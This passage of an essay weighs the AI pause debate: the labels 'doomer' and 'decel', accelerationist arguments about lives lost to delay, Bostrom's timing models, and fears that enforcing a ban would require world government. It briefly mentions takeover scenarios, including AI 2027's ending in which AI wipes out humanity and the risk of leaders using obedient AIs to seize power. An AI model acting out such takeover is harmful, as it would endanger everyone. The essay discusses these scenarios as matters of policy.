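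The last of these is a fair test, because anyone can check whether a writer admits the costs. Yudkowsky admitted the gravest one when he openly accepted some risk of nuclear war, and this time Thierer and his colleagues quoted him accurately. The test about state intervention is circular. A demand for drastic action is a sign of panic only if the danger is too small to justify it, and the two sides disagree about the size of the danger.

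Their examples also differ in kind. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, had called for a permanent ban on advanced AI in many industries, but his stated aim was economic security. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had written that if a superintelligence wiped out humanity, the cause would probably be competence combined with the wrong goals, not malice or consciousness. He was making a frightening forecast, but also arguing against the picture of AI in *The Terminator*. A reader of the list could easily mistake Cuenco's protectionism for part of the argument about extinction.

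"Decel" and "doomer" spread more widely than "technopanic" although, unlike that term, they came with neither a definition nor an admission that some critics were sensible. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) featured "decel" in July, next to "e/acc" and "slop". Merriam-Webster quotes a January 2025 Ars Technica article in which critics call prominent backers of a California AI bill "AI doomers". By July 2025, Merriam-Webster's entry for "doomer" listed AI before the climate as an example of what a doomer might be pessimistic about.

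The vocabulary also reached people close to government. In June 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI and had quarrelled with Anthropic, used the word "doomerism". "Decel" was even used against politicians whom accelerationists had supported. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the insult to Trump, who is not an effective altruist.

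### What the words assume

"Doomer" combines an estimate of how likely catastrophe is with a view about policy, but people can hold one without the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner found the risk of catastrophe scary but opposed the pause, so anyone who thinks of him as a doomer will probably guess wrong about what he wants done. Conversely, somebody who thinks catastrophe very unlikely may still want strict rules because the stakes are so high.

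Merriam-Webster's definition of "doomer" also includes the belief that effort is futile, which few people who lobby for laws hold. The peak-oil forum member who protested in 2005 made the same point. Yudkowsky comes closest to the full definition, since he expects everyone to die and wants a worldwide halt. The word is rude but not very inaccurate for him, although even he keeps asking governments to act.

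"Decel" combines opposition to one technology with opposition to growth. In late 2023, Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* explained decels as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers", although degrowth is a separate movement that wants rich economies to produce and consume less. The investor Joe Lonsdale made the same connection when he introduced Verdon to his audience, calling e/acc a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". Andreessen's manifesto had encouraged this connection by listing "existential risk" beside "sustainability" and "de-growth" among the names of a single campaign against technology.

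The Cambridge Dictionary's example of a "decel" fits its definition poorly. The dictionary defines a decel as someone who thinks that AI "and other new technologies" are moving too fast and that progress should slow down. The example, from TechCrunch, counts Elon Musk as a decel because he signed the pause letter, but it also describes decels as still wanting to build new AI. Musk makes rockets and electric cars, helped fund the start of OpenAI, and launched another AI company a few months after signing.

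An accelerationist could reply that intentions don't matter. If AI is going to cure diseases and supply most of the growth of the coming decades, then slowing AI slows nearly all progress, even if the people who want to slow it support other technologies. This may be right, but it is a prediction about AI, and people who call someone a "decel" present it as a description of what that person wants.

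### The argument on LessWrong

The people whom critics called doomers also argued about the word among themselves. A contributor to LessWrong objected that it turns a belief, which people should be ready to revise on new evidence, into an identity and then a tribe. Outsiders had chosen the label, often to mock, and few of its targets had adopted it. It was also vague. The contributor had assumed that a doomer put the chance of catastrophe above roughly 80%, but several people asked at a party understood the word differently. The contributor preferred "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned", and liked a longer phrase with a number in it even better, because people might discuss the arguments instead of each other if labels took more words.

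Some readers agreed, and one called the word a slur that lets people ignore a whole argument. Others reported that staff at organisations working on AI risk used it among themselves without malice. The most pointed reply came from a commenter who said that doomers had left everyone else without a usable name for them. The commenter said they had called themselves the AI safety community until Yudkowsky campaigned to replace that with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which had not caught on. The commenter argued that people were bound to call them something, because they were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, and that a rude name was better than an inaccurate one.

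Much of this argument is sound. A movement that asks for laws can't expect its opponents to write out a probability estimate every time they mention it. Another reader noticed that "AI pessimist" is also flawed, because it fits Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are equally scathing about AI and predictions of doom. But the commenter was too quick to dismiss the name "AI safety". Yudkowsky may have given up on it, but most people in the field kept using it, and it describes their work without implying how frightened they are.

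### Insults in the other direction

Verdon has repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult", and safety advocates and their sympathisers have been rude in return. A businessman quoted by Dodds called e/acc "a cult". In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, one contributor called Verdon's version of e/acc "weak and cowardly" and "completely anti-human" because it means giving in to whatever the universe is doing anyway.

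A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* complained of "smears" that accelerationists would accept an AI that kills everyone. Verdon had partly invited the charge by writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. But accepting that minds might move into machines is different from wanting people dead, and the commenter pointed out that Verdon thought a world with less consciousness would be worse.

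The closest counterpart to "doomer" is "AI risk denier". In the LessWrong debate, one participant thought critics of AI safety would justify "doomer" by saying the other side had started it with that phrase. When asked whether anyone had really used it, the participant remembered a particular meme on Twitter but could not find it, so it remains unclear which insult came first. "Denier" is no fairer than "doomer". It suggests that someone is rejecting an established fact, like people who deny that the climate is warming, but nobody has established how large the risk from AI is.

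## The accelerationist case against delay

Accelerationists argued that slowing AI kills people who would otherwise have lived. The best-known version of this argument is in Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Verdon published a more abstract version in 2022 that starts from the physics of energy.

### Growth, markets and preventable deaths

Andreessen begins with growth because he thinks everything good depends on it. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. As he sees it, rich countries are losing people and natural resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth indefinitely.

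He leaves the choice of technologies to markets. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want and can do is scattered among millions of them, so no central office could collect it. Prices convey some of this knowledge. When something is scarce, its price rises, which attracts entrepreneurs who find ways to supply it more cheaply. A planner who had to approve the uses of a new technology in advance would miss most of them. The graphics chips that now train AI models, for example, were first sold for video games.

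Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, the public loses about fifty times as much from a delay as the companies do. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the argument because an investor is making it. But the estimate is an average over technologies already in use, so it is poor evidence about a technology that might kill people.

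Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to find cures and prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, are "a form of murder". If AI will save many lives, then some people will die because of delay. An AI safety advocate can accept that and still object that Andreessen counts the deaths delay would cause but not the deaths AI might cause.

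His premises don't justify the word "murder." Libertarians usually distinguish killing from failing to rescue, and few of them would call a man a murderer for buying a boat when he could have paid for malaria nets. But a government that bans a cure forcibly stops other people from rescuing, as libertarians have long complained the FDA does. So the charge has some force against a compulsory ban but almost none against a laboratory that chooses to wait. If statistical deaths count as murder, the charge also applies to accelerationists, because releasing an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone would kill 82 million people on average.

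Andreessen doesn't argue in the manifesto that the chance is lower than that. He puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, and he promises to explain to people who hold such ideas that their fears are unwarranted. The closest he comes to giving a reason is his belief that people will always be the masters of technology, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. That has mostly been true of problems that left people time to work on them. He leaves the risk out of his calculation in the manifesto, though he had dismissed it at greater length in a June essay, where he also accused some supporters of regulation of seeking rules they stood to profit from.

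Andreessen's best evidence that caution can kill is nuclear power, which Hanson had also cited. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. America built only a fraction of them and kept burning coal, whose smoke shortens many lives. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, which he believes was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians more often trace it to German clean-air policy in the 1970s, but the harm he points to is real. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because even the worst reactor accident leaves survivors to learn from it, and safety advocates fear that an AI disaster might not.

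### Verdon's argument from physics

Verdon, posting as beff, borrowed an idea from the physicist Jeremy England in the July 2022 notes he wrote with bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder. The idea is that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more energy and disperse it. Verdon sees life as one result of this tendency, because organisms feed and multiply, and intelligence as a faster way for them to find things to feed on. He treats companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of these organisms are most useful to civilisation. He wants people to help this process along, which he calls following the "will of the universe".

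One reader replied with a story about a doctor who explains the nitrogen cycle to a woman with cancer instead of treating her, on the grounds that the universe would rather have her nutrients back. The reader was right that a natural tendency gives nobody a reason to want its results.

Verdon's case against regulators is better, and it doesn't need the physics. He thinks they work from crude models of what a new rule will do, in a society too complex for anyone to predict. Total surveillance wouldn't help, because they would still have to reduce what they saw to what a person could understand. If the people at the top are corrupt, everyone below them suffers. He also cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. Regulation makes people behave more alike, so he thinks it makes a society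 adapt more slowly.

These are good reasons to distrust a government that wants to plan what people will use AI for. They are weaker against a single prohibition, because a state can forbid private nuclear weapons without a model of the whole economy. Fisher's theorem is also an awkward choice, because selection works by eliminating failures, which helps a population only if some members survive. And fitness in the theorem means success at reproducing, so selecting for it would favour AI systems that spread, whether or not they were good for people.

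The founders acknowledge some dangers. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord as calling work on aligning AI with human welfare valuable "reliability engineering", while still wanting the "apocalyptoids" to lose. When the founders debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen, one topic was doomerism's "unpriced opportunity cost of upside". The argument is that people who dwell on what could go wrong overlook the benefits they give up by waiting.

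That argument is in tension with the movement's belief that technological progress is inevitable. Santiago Cortés quoted an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If nobody can stop it, regulators can't cause many deaths by trying. An accelerationist could answer that governments can slow a technology for decades in one country, as they did with nuclear power. That is plausible, but it means that people choose how fast AI develops and need a way to choose well.

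Andreessen and Verdon also disagree about who should benefit. Andreessen insists that markets and machines work for people. Verdon has no special attachment to human bodies, so the loss of existing human lives can't matter as much in his doctrine. Andreessen listed Verdon's and bayeslord's accounts among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and readers could easily confuse his doctrine with Verdon's.

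### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, while extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people. Thirty million is 0.37% of 8.2 billion, so a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.6% would justify the delay, but cutting it only to 4.9% would not.

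| Length of delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Half | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| One year | A tenth | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| One year | Half | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| One year | All | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| Ten years | Half | 300 million | 3.7 points |

Much of the disagreement depends on how large people think the risk is. If it is 33%, as Scott Alexander estimates, a one-year pause has to remove only about a ninetieth of the risk to be justified. If it is 1%, the same pause has to remove more than a third, which is a lot for one year. If it is 5%, as Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates, a ten-year pause would have to remove almost three quarters.

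The speed at which cures arrive makes little difference to the total. If AI's medical benefits build up over twenty years and a pause delays the whole schedule by one year, the pause still leads to 30 million deaths, though they come later. Whether the pause delays the schedule at all matters more. The 2023 letter would have left existing systems in use, and new drugs have to go through clinical trials however quickly they are discovered. If a year's halt to the largest training runs delayed medicine by only a month, it would lead to 2.5 million deaths and break even at 0.03 points. Mother Jones objected that existing tools could reduce child and maternal deaths, which suggests that some of those 60 million people could be saved without more intelligence.

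Accelerationists can reply that the benefit of a pause is even more doubtful than its harm. If careful developers stop and careless ones catch up, the risk rises, and the pause can't justify the loss of any lives. Nobody has measured how a pause would affect the risk. The calculation shows only how large a reduction in risk advocates of a pause have to defend.

Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours caution. If ordinary medicine gives each person it saves another ten years, a year's delay loses 300 million years of life. Extinction would take about forty years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion in all, so the break-even point falls to 0.09 percentage points. If AI cured ageing, each person it saved would gain centuries, but extinction would also take centuries from everyone else, so the break-even point would return to roughly its level when counting lives.

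Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If another 100 billion people would be born after us, which would take less than 800 years at today's birth rate, the threshold drops to 0.03 points, and it drops further if humanity might last longer.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) extended that reasoning to space settlement, estimating that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion human lives. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A year's delay loses about a billionth of what people could do with them, whereas cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth. He concluded that such a cut would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

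The same paper contains the opposite case. On a person-affecting view, people matter if they exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. People alive today will die if the technology comes too late for them. Bostrom wrote that someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, and should care more about speed.

Bostrom (2026) worked out the case against delay in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day.

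He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than the 40 they would get if it were never launched, as long as x is below 97%. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

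Hardly anyone wants to wait for ever, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky seems to favour building superintelligence eventually. So he also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. The best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

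| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The top row follows from simple arithmetic, even though it looks mad. If the danger will never shrink, a 5% chance of 1,400 years works out to 70 years on average, which is more than 40.

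The model overstates the case against delay. With a starting risk of 20%, a year's wait has to cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, five times the 0.37 above. Part of the difference is that Bostrom assumes AI would prevent almost all deaths. The rest comes from the death rate, m₀, which he sets at 2.5% a year to match the 40 years people have left. Only about 0.73% of people die each year, because most are young enough to have decades left. Using that figure lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost twelve years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still far longer than eight months. At a starting risk of 5% and the same rate of safety progress, the best choice is still to launch at once.

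The results also depend heavily on how people value the future. When the risk is 50% and safety work can't reduce it, launching at once is best if people value a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. If they discount the future by 3% a year, never launching is best. But if life after launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

Bostrom's practical advice is less drastic than the top row. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. He favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing before full release, typically for months or a few years. This contradicts Andreessen, who considers all deceleration wrong, but it also doesn't support the 2023 letter, since a pause at GPT-4 would have come too early to be much use. Bostrom would rather have the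 leading developer use its lead over competitors for safety work than have a government impose a halt. He worries that a moratorium could push work into secret military programmes, become permanent or need a control apparatus that turns totalitarian.

Bostrom also argues that delay would harm the old, the sick and the poor most. They have the least to lose from a gamble and are the least able to wait, so a policy that gives them extra weight should move faster. This is a stronger moral argument than any in the manifesto. It would be weaker if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom grants that much longer delays might then be best.

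He warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was blunter in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026). He summed up the argument as "we should go for it", though he noted that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accused Bostrom of leaving out the future people whom his earlier work had put first, and of protecting himself with a disclaimer. Bostrom was open about the omission, since his paper's subtitle refers to "existing people", and governments seldom plan for people in the distant future anyway. Häggström also guessed, perhaps correctly, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life.

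Häggström's objection about consent is the hardest to answer. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he complained that Bostrom didn't mention consent at all. Libertarians should take this seriously, because they usually object when one person endangers another without permission. A company that builds a dangerous machine creates a new risk for everyone, while a patient who dies waiting for a cure dies of an existing disease. Accelerationists can reply that the dying haven't consented to a pause either, but the two cases are equal only if the danger is imaginary, so the argument again depends on the estimate that Andreessen left out.

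### How other optimists received the manifesto

In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis was delighted by the manifesto and said it confirmed the main ideas of his own book, which Andreessen had endorsed. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* endorses the wider movement with more reservations. Its writer is more moderate in practice but thinks the tech world needs a strong dose of libertarianism.

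Others liked Andreessen's optimism but disliked how he treated opponents as enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) praised him as an iconic technologist and thinker but said he "jumps the shark" near the end. Fortune (2023) said that he spent much of the essay attacking opponents, despite its cheerful title. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shared much of the enthusiasm but wanted to favour technologies that protect people. According to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed him earlier that year, on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments.

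Andreessen's list of enemies also left him open to the objection that slowing one technology is not degrowth. He could reply that slowing AI would slow everything else, because he treats intelligence and energy as the two resources on which all other progress depends. But that reply assumes that medicine needs the most powerful general systems, when narrower ones might find many of the same cures.

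In 2025 critics were still treating Verdon's movement and Andreessen's optimism as one ideology. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objected to the choice "accelerate or die", which it attributed to a movement led by Verdon and embraced by Andreessen. Bostrom's tables support the objection, since many of the best options in them are to wait a few months or years.

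Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has not disowned the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto. The firm has also spent heavily on politics. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a hostile survey of the firm's investments, Johnston (2026) reported that the firm had helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws.

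The two partners had backed Donald Trump in 2024, saying they would support any candidate who favoured their agenda for small technology companies. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (June 2026) argued that Trump was now "shutting down AI" and that the partners had really wanted access and power. Their motives are hard to establish from outside. But if slowing AI is a form of murder, as Andreessen wrote in 2023, the charge applies to a president he supported as much as to the pause letter's signatories.

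## The charge of world government

Accelerationists count the lives that delay would cost. Other critics, most of them libertarians, worry more about what governments would have to do to enforce the delay. Their argument against banning advanced AI, or pausing it for long, has four steps:

1. A ban works only if every country that could build the technology obeys it, because otherwise the work moves to the countries that don't.
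2. Making every country obey takes surveillance of anyone who might cheat and force against anyone who does.
3. Whoever holds such powers over the whole world may never give them up, and no outside state would be left to make them.
4. A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived it.

AI safety advocates can hardly dispute the last step, since they define existential risk to include the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, treats the danger as a serious long-term problem. *Singleton*, a post on LessWrong, grants that a single world government would reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but makes an exception for a stable tyranny with mass surveillance. The disagreement is over the first three steps.

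### Caplan's warning

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, made the argument in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, long before anyone proposed to pause AI. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century had been so short-lived. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. If such regimes always decay, the danger passes by itself, but if these were only unlucky, a future one might last indefinitely.

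Caplan's answer, which he previewed on Econlib (2005), was that a totalitarian state has a succession problem because it needs new leaders who believe as firmly as the old ones. While freer countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn from them, which demoralises those leaders, or fall behind. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan therefore warned against any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

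On Econlib (2008), he repeated the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He found it particularly frightening that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the reason for uniting the world, and that the union could turn out worse than the feared disaster. But he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the thought that campaigns against global warming or asteroids might lead to tyranny.

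Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same figure for an AI catastrophe within twenty. The comparison is unfair to Caplan, though, because his estimate includes all the futures in which nobody sets up a world government. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, guessed that if somebody did, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50%, but still too high to risk. People who worry about AI reason about extinction in the same way, so neither side can criticize the other for acting on a modest probability of something terrible.

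Libertarians also object that people could not escape a bad world government, whereas people who suffer under a bad government today can sometimes leave for a better one. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts this first among the dangers of world government.

### What Bostrom endorsed

Critics who want to show that AI safety leads to a world state usually quote Bostrom. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

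His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. By devastation he meant the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

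General protection would require policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states. To illustrate the policing, Bostrom described a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" in "patriot monitoring stations" check whatever the software flags. Before the paper appeared in a journal, one sympathetic reader warned that people would report this passage as a policy proposal. In April 2019 the website Futurism ran a story headlined "Professor: Total Surveillance Is the Only Way to Save Humanity".

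Bostrom made a narrower claim. He wrote that the possibility of a black ball gives people a reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He offered "no judgment about the overall balance" of reasons for and against. He warned that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He suggested modest measures, such as tracking key materials in biotechnology and running background checks on people who work in certain laboratories.

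He did go further than some of his defenders admit. He wrote that a higher risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, and that a surveillance system might have to exist before anyone knew it was needed. He thought that if one person could start a plague that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens to protect their privacy would be a delinquent member of the international community. Libertarians have good reason to find that alarming, but they are wrong to treat his conditional argument as a plan.

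Bostrom's freedom tag is meant for dangers that one person could create with widely available materials. He mentioned AI in a different context, among technologies that might tempt states to strike first. For that problem he wanted states to reach agreement, and he suspected that more domestic surveillance could even make it worse. His most notorious passage, on the freedom tag, therefore applies to AI only if a dangerous system becomes cheap enough for one person to build.

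In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and worried about relying too heavily on governance. A commenter on another critique, Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), objected that Bostrom would agree about the dangers of totalitarianism and had never offered surveillance as a cure for everything.

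### From the urn to the pause

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), which the R Street Institute published that June, applied these worries to the proposals that followed the pause letter. Thierer treated Bostrom as the leading theorist of global AI control. Citing the Futurism story, he reported that Bostrom admits the dangers of mass surveillance but "suggests it is worth the sacrifice to save humanity". In his own paper, Bostrom declined to make that judgement. Thierer also credited Bostrom with proposing five control mechanisms, but Bostrom had listed them as candidates and found most too weak.

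Thierer's practical objections hold despite these mistakes. He asked who would set up, pay for and run a global regulator, and doubted that the United Nations could persuade every government to open its laboratories. Scientists who feared that inspectors would leak their secrets might give up useful work along with dangerous work. Some states would sign and cheat, as South Africa and Iraq did after the 1972 biological weapons treaty. He preferred constant communication between governments, informal norms and professional codes, though he accepted that killer robots might need some precautionary rules.

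He argued that a global regulator could not work and would be repressive. Both can be true, as when a government's drug enforcement is harsh but fails to stop the trade. But a regulator that can't find a hidden data centre is unlikely to be able to rule the world permanently.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, separated the two objections when effective altruists debated a pause on their forum later in 2023. She thought a global pause was very unlikely, and that the system needed to enforce one would increase the risk of permanent tyranny too much. She argued mostly against the kind of pause governments might really impose, which she said would push research underground and into less careful countries while chips kept improving. At the usual rate, computing would be sixteen times cheaper after ten years, so AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended.

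That leap matters to the third step of the argument because it gives governments a reason never to end the pause. Matthew Barnett, another participant, made this point explicitly. He recalled that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a complete phase-out. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

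Barnett gave the most detailed argument that such a ban would need a police state. He argued that a country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and that governments have failed for decades to close tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller. Some countries would never join voluntarily, so the rest might have to go to war with them. The banned technology would also get cheaper. Using one estimate of the human brain's computing power, he estimated that people might eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times more expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.

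Better algorithms would make a ban even harder to enforce, because they come from small experiments and published ideas. Barnett thought that stopping them would take a worldwide police force that suppressed what people ordinarily consider free speech. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades plausibly required a global police state.

He did not say that advocates of a pause wanted one. He called his conclusion uncertain, and he would have accepted a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, which he doubted. He also did not reject a short pause. His argument therefore seriously challenges Yudkowsky's indefinite halt but has little bearing on the six-month pause the letter's signatories requested.

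### Thiel's Antichrist

In September and October 2025 Thiel gave four closed lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition comes to rule the world before its end. Thiel's story closely resembles Caplan's. In his account, the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul, and frightened people would give him a single world state. For Thiel, Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky fit this description because they warn of disaster and ask for limits that would have to apply everywhere.

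Thiel treated the disasters as real possibilities. He thought people should fear both the Antichrist and Armageddon, but had learned to fear only Armageddon. He has feared a world state since his years as a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, whereas Yudkowsky changed his own mind about a worldwide ban.

Thiel's biblical version of the argument is worse in one respect. Caplan asked how likely tyranny is and what would make it more likely, which people can discuss with evidence. Thiel treats a warning about catastrophe as itself a sign of the would-be tyrant, but an honest person who had found a real danger would give the same warning. Thiel is also awkwardly placed to make the argument, because he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. In a June 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested that an Antichrist might use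 the tools Thiel was building. Thiel replied that he didn't think that was what he was doing.

### The hopeful ending of *AI 2027*

A year later, in Reason in September 2026, Matthew Petti argued that fear of superintelligence was leading would-be regulators to hand the technology to an unaccountable monopoly. A ban on uncontrolled research, "enforced through tyrannical means", would, he wrote, leave the public ignorant of what AI could do and without the tools to defend itself. For evidence, he took "perhaps the clearest effective altruist vision" from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues, including Scott Alexander.

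The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading American company races ahead and its AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a committee votes six to four to slow down, and people stay in control. Petti called the happier ending dystopian. As he described it, the government forces the AI companies together under the President and bullies China into accepting international control of advanced computers, and the story ends with a "highly-federalized world government" run by a benevolent AI.

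Much of that is accurate. In the scenario, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to the leader, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The phrase about world government also appears near the end, though the federation has the United Nations' name and is plainly under American control. Petti's phrase "benevolent AI" makes it sound as if no human is in charge.

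But the authors don't recommend this ending. In a box just before it, headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", they write that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", though they do endorse choosing to slow down over racing. They also discuss at length the danger that a president or a company executive might use obedient AIs to seize power, so they can hardly regard the committee's authority as harmless. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), though sympathetic, objects that the happy ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

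The ending is also weak evidence for the four-step argument, because nobody in it bans superintelligence. The company builds superintelligence after a brief slowdown, and world government comes later, as a result of the technology. If the story contains a political warning, it is that whoever wins the race may end up running the world.

By the time Petti wrote, the same group had published its recommendations. *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", describes a world in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this scenario was a recommendation, unlike the earlier one, which was a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a deal between all the major powers and a "verified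 slowdown", with several companies in several countries moving forward slowly.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Plan A would not create a global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check. They add that the plan aims to spread power widely and keep everything reversible, which answers the third step, at least as an intention. The authors give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Plan A isn't a world government, though a critic can still call it very ambitious statecraft.

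### Arms control and the chip factories

Countries already restrict some weapons worldwide without a world government. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites in countries that remain sovereign. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Thierer himself noted that the number of warheads fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000. Another agency inspects chemical plants, and by 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapon its members had declared.

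These treaties are evidence against the claim that global rules need a global government, but they don't show that the rules always work or never involve force. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, which allowed the Soviet Union to violate it on such a scale, and Israel has bombed reactors to stop its neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. Thierer also suspected that nuclear weapons stayed rare largely because they are hard to make, and he doubted that cost would hold back software. Belrose thought the chemical weapons treaty was an especially weak precedent, because poison gas is of little use to anyone, while advanced AI would be useful for almost everything.

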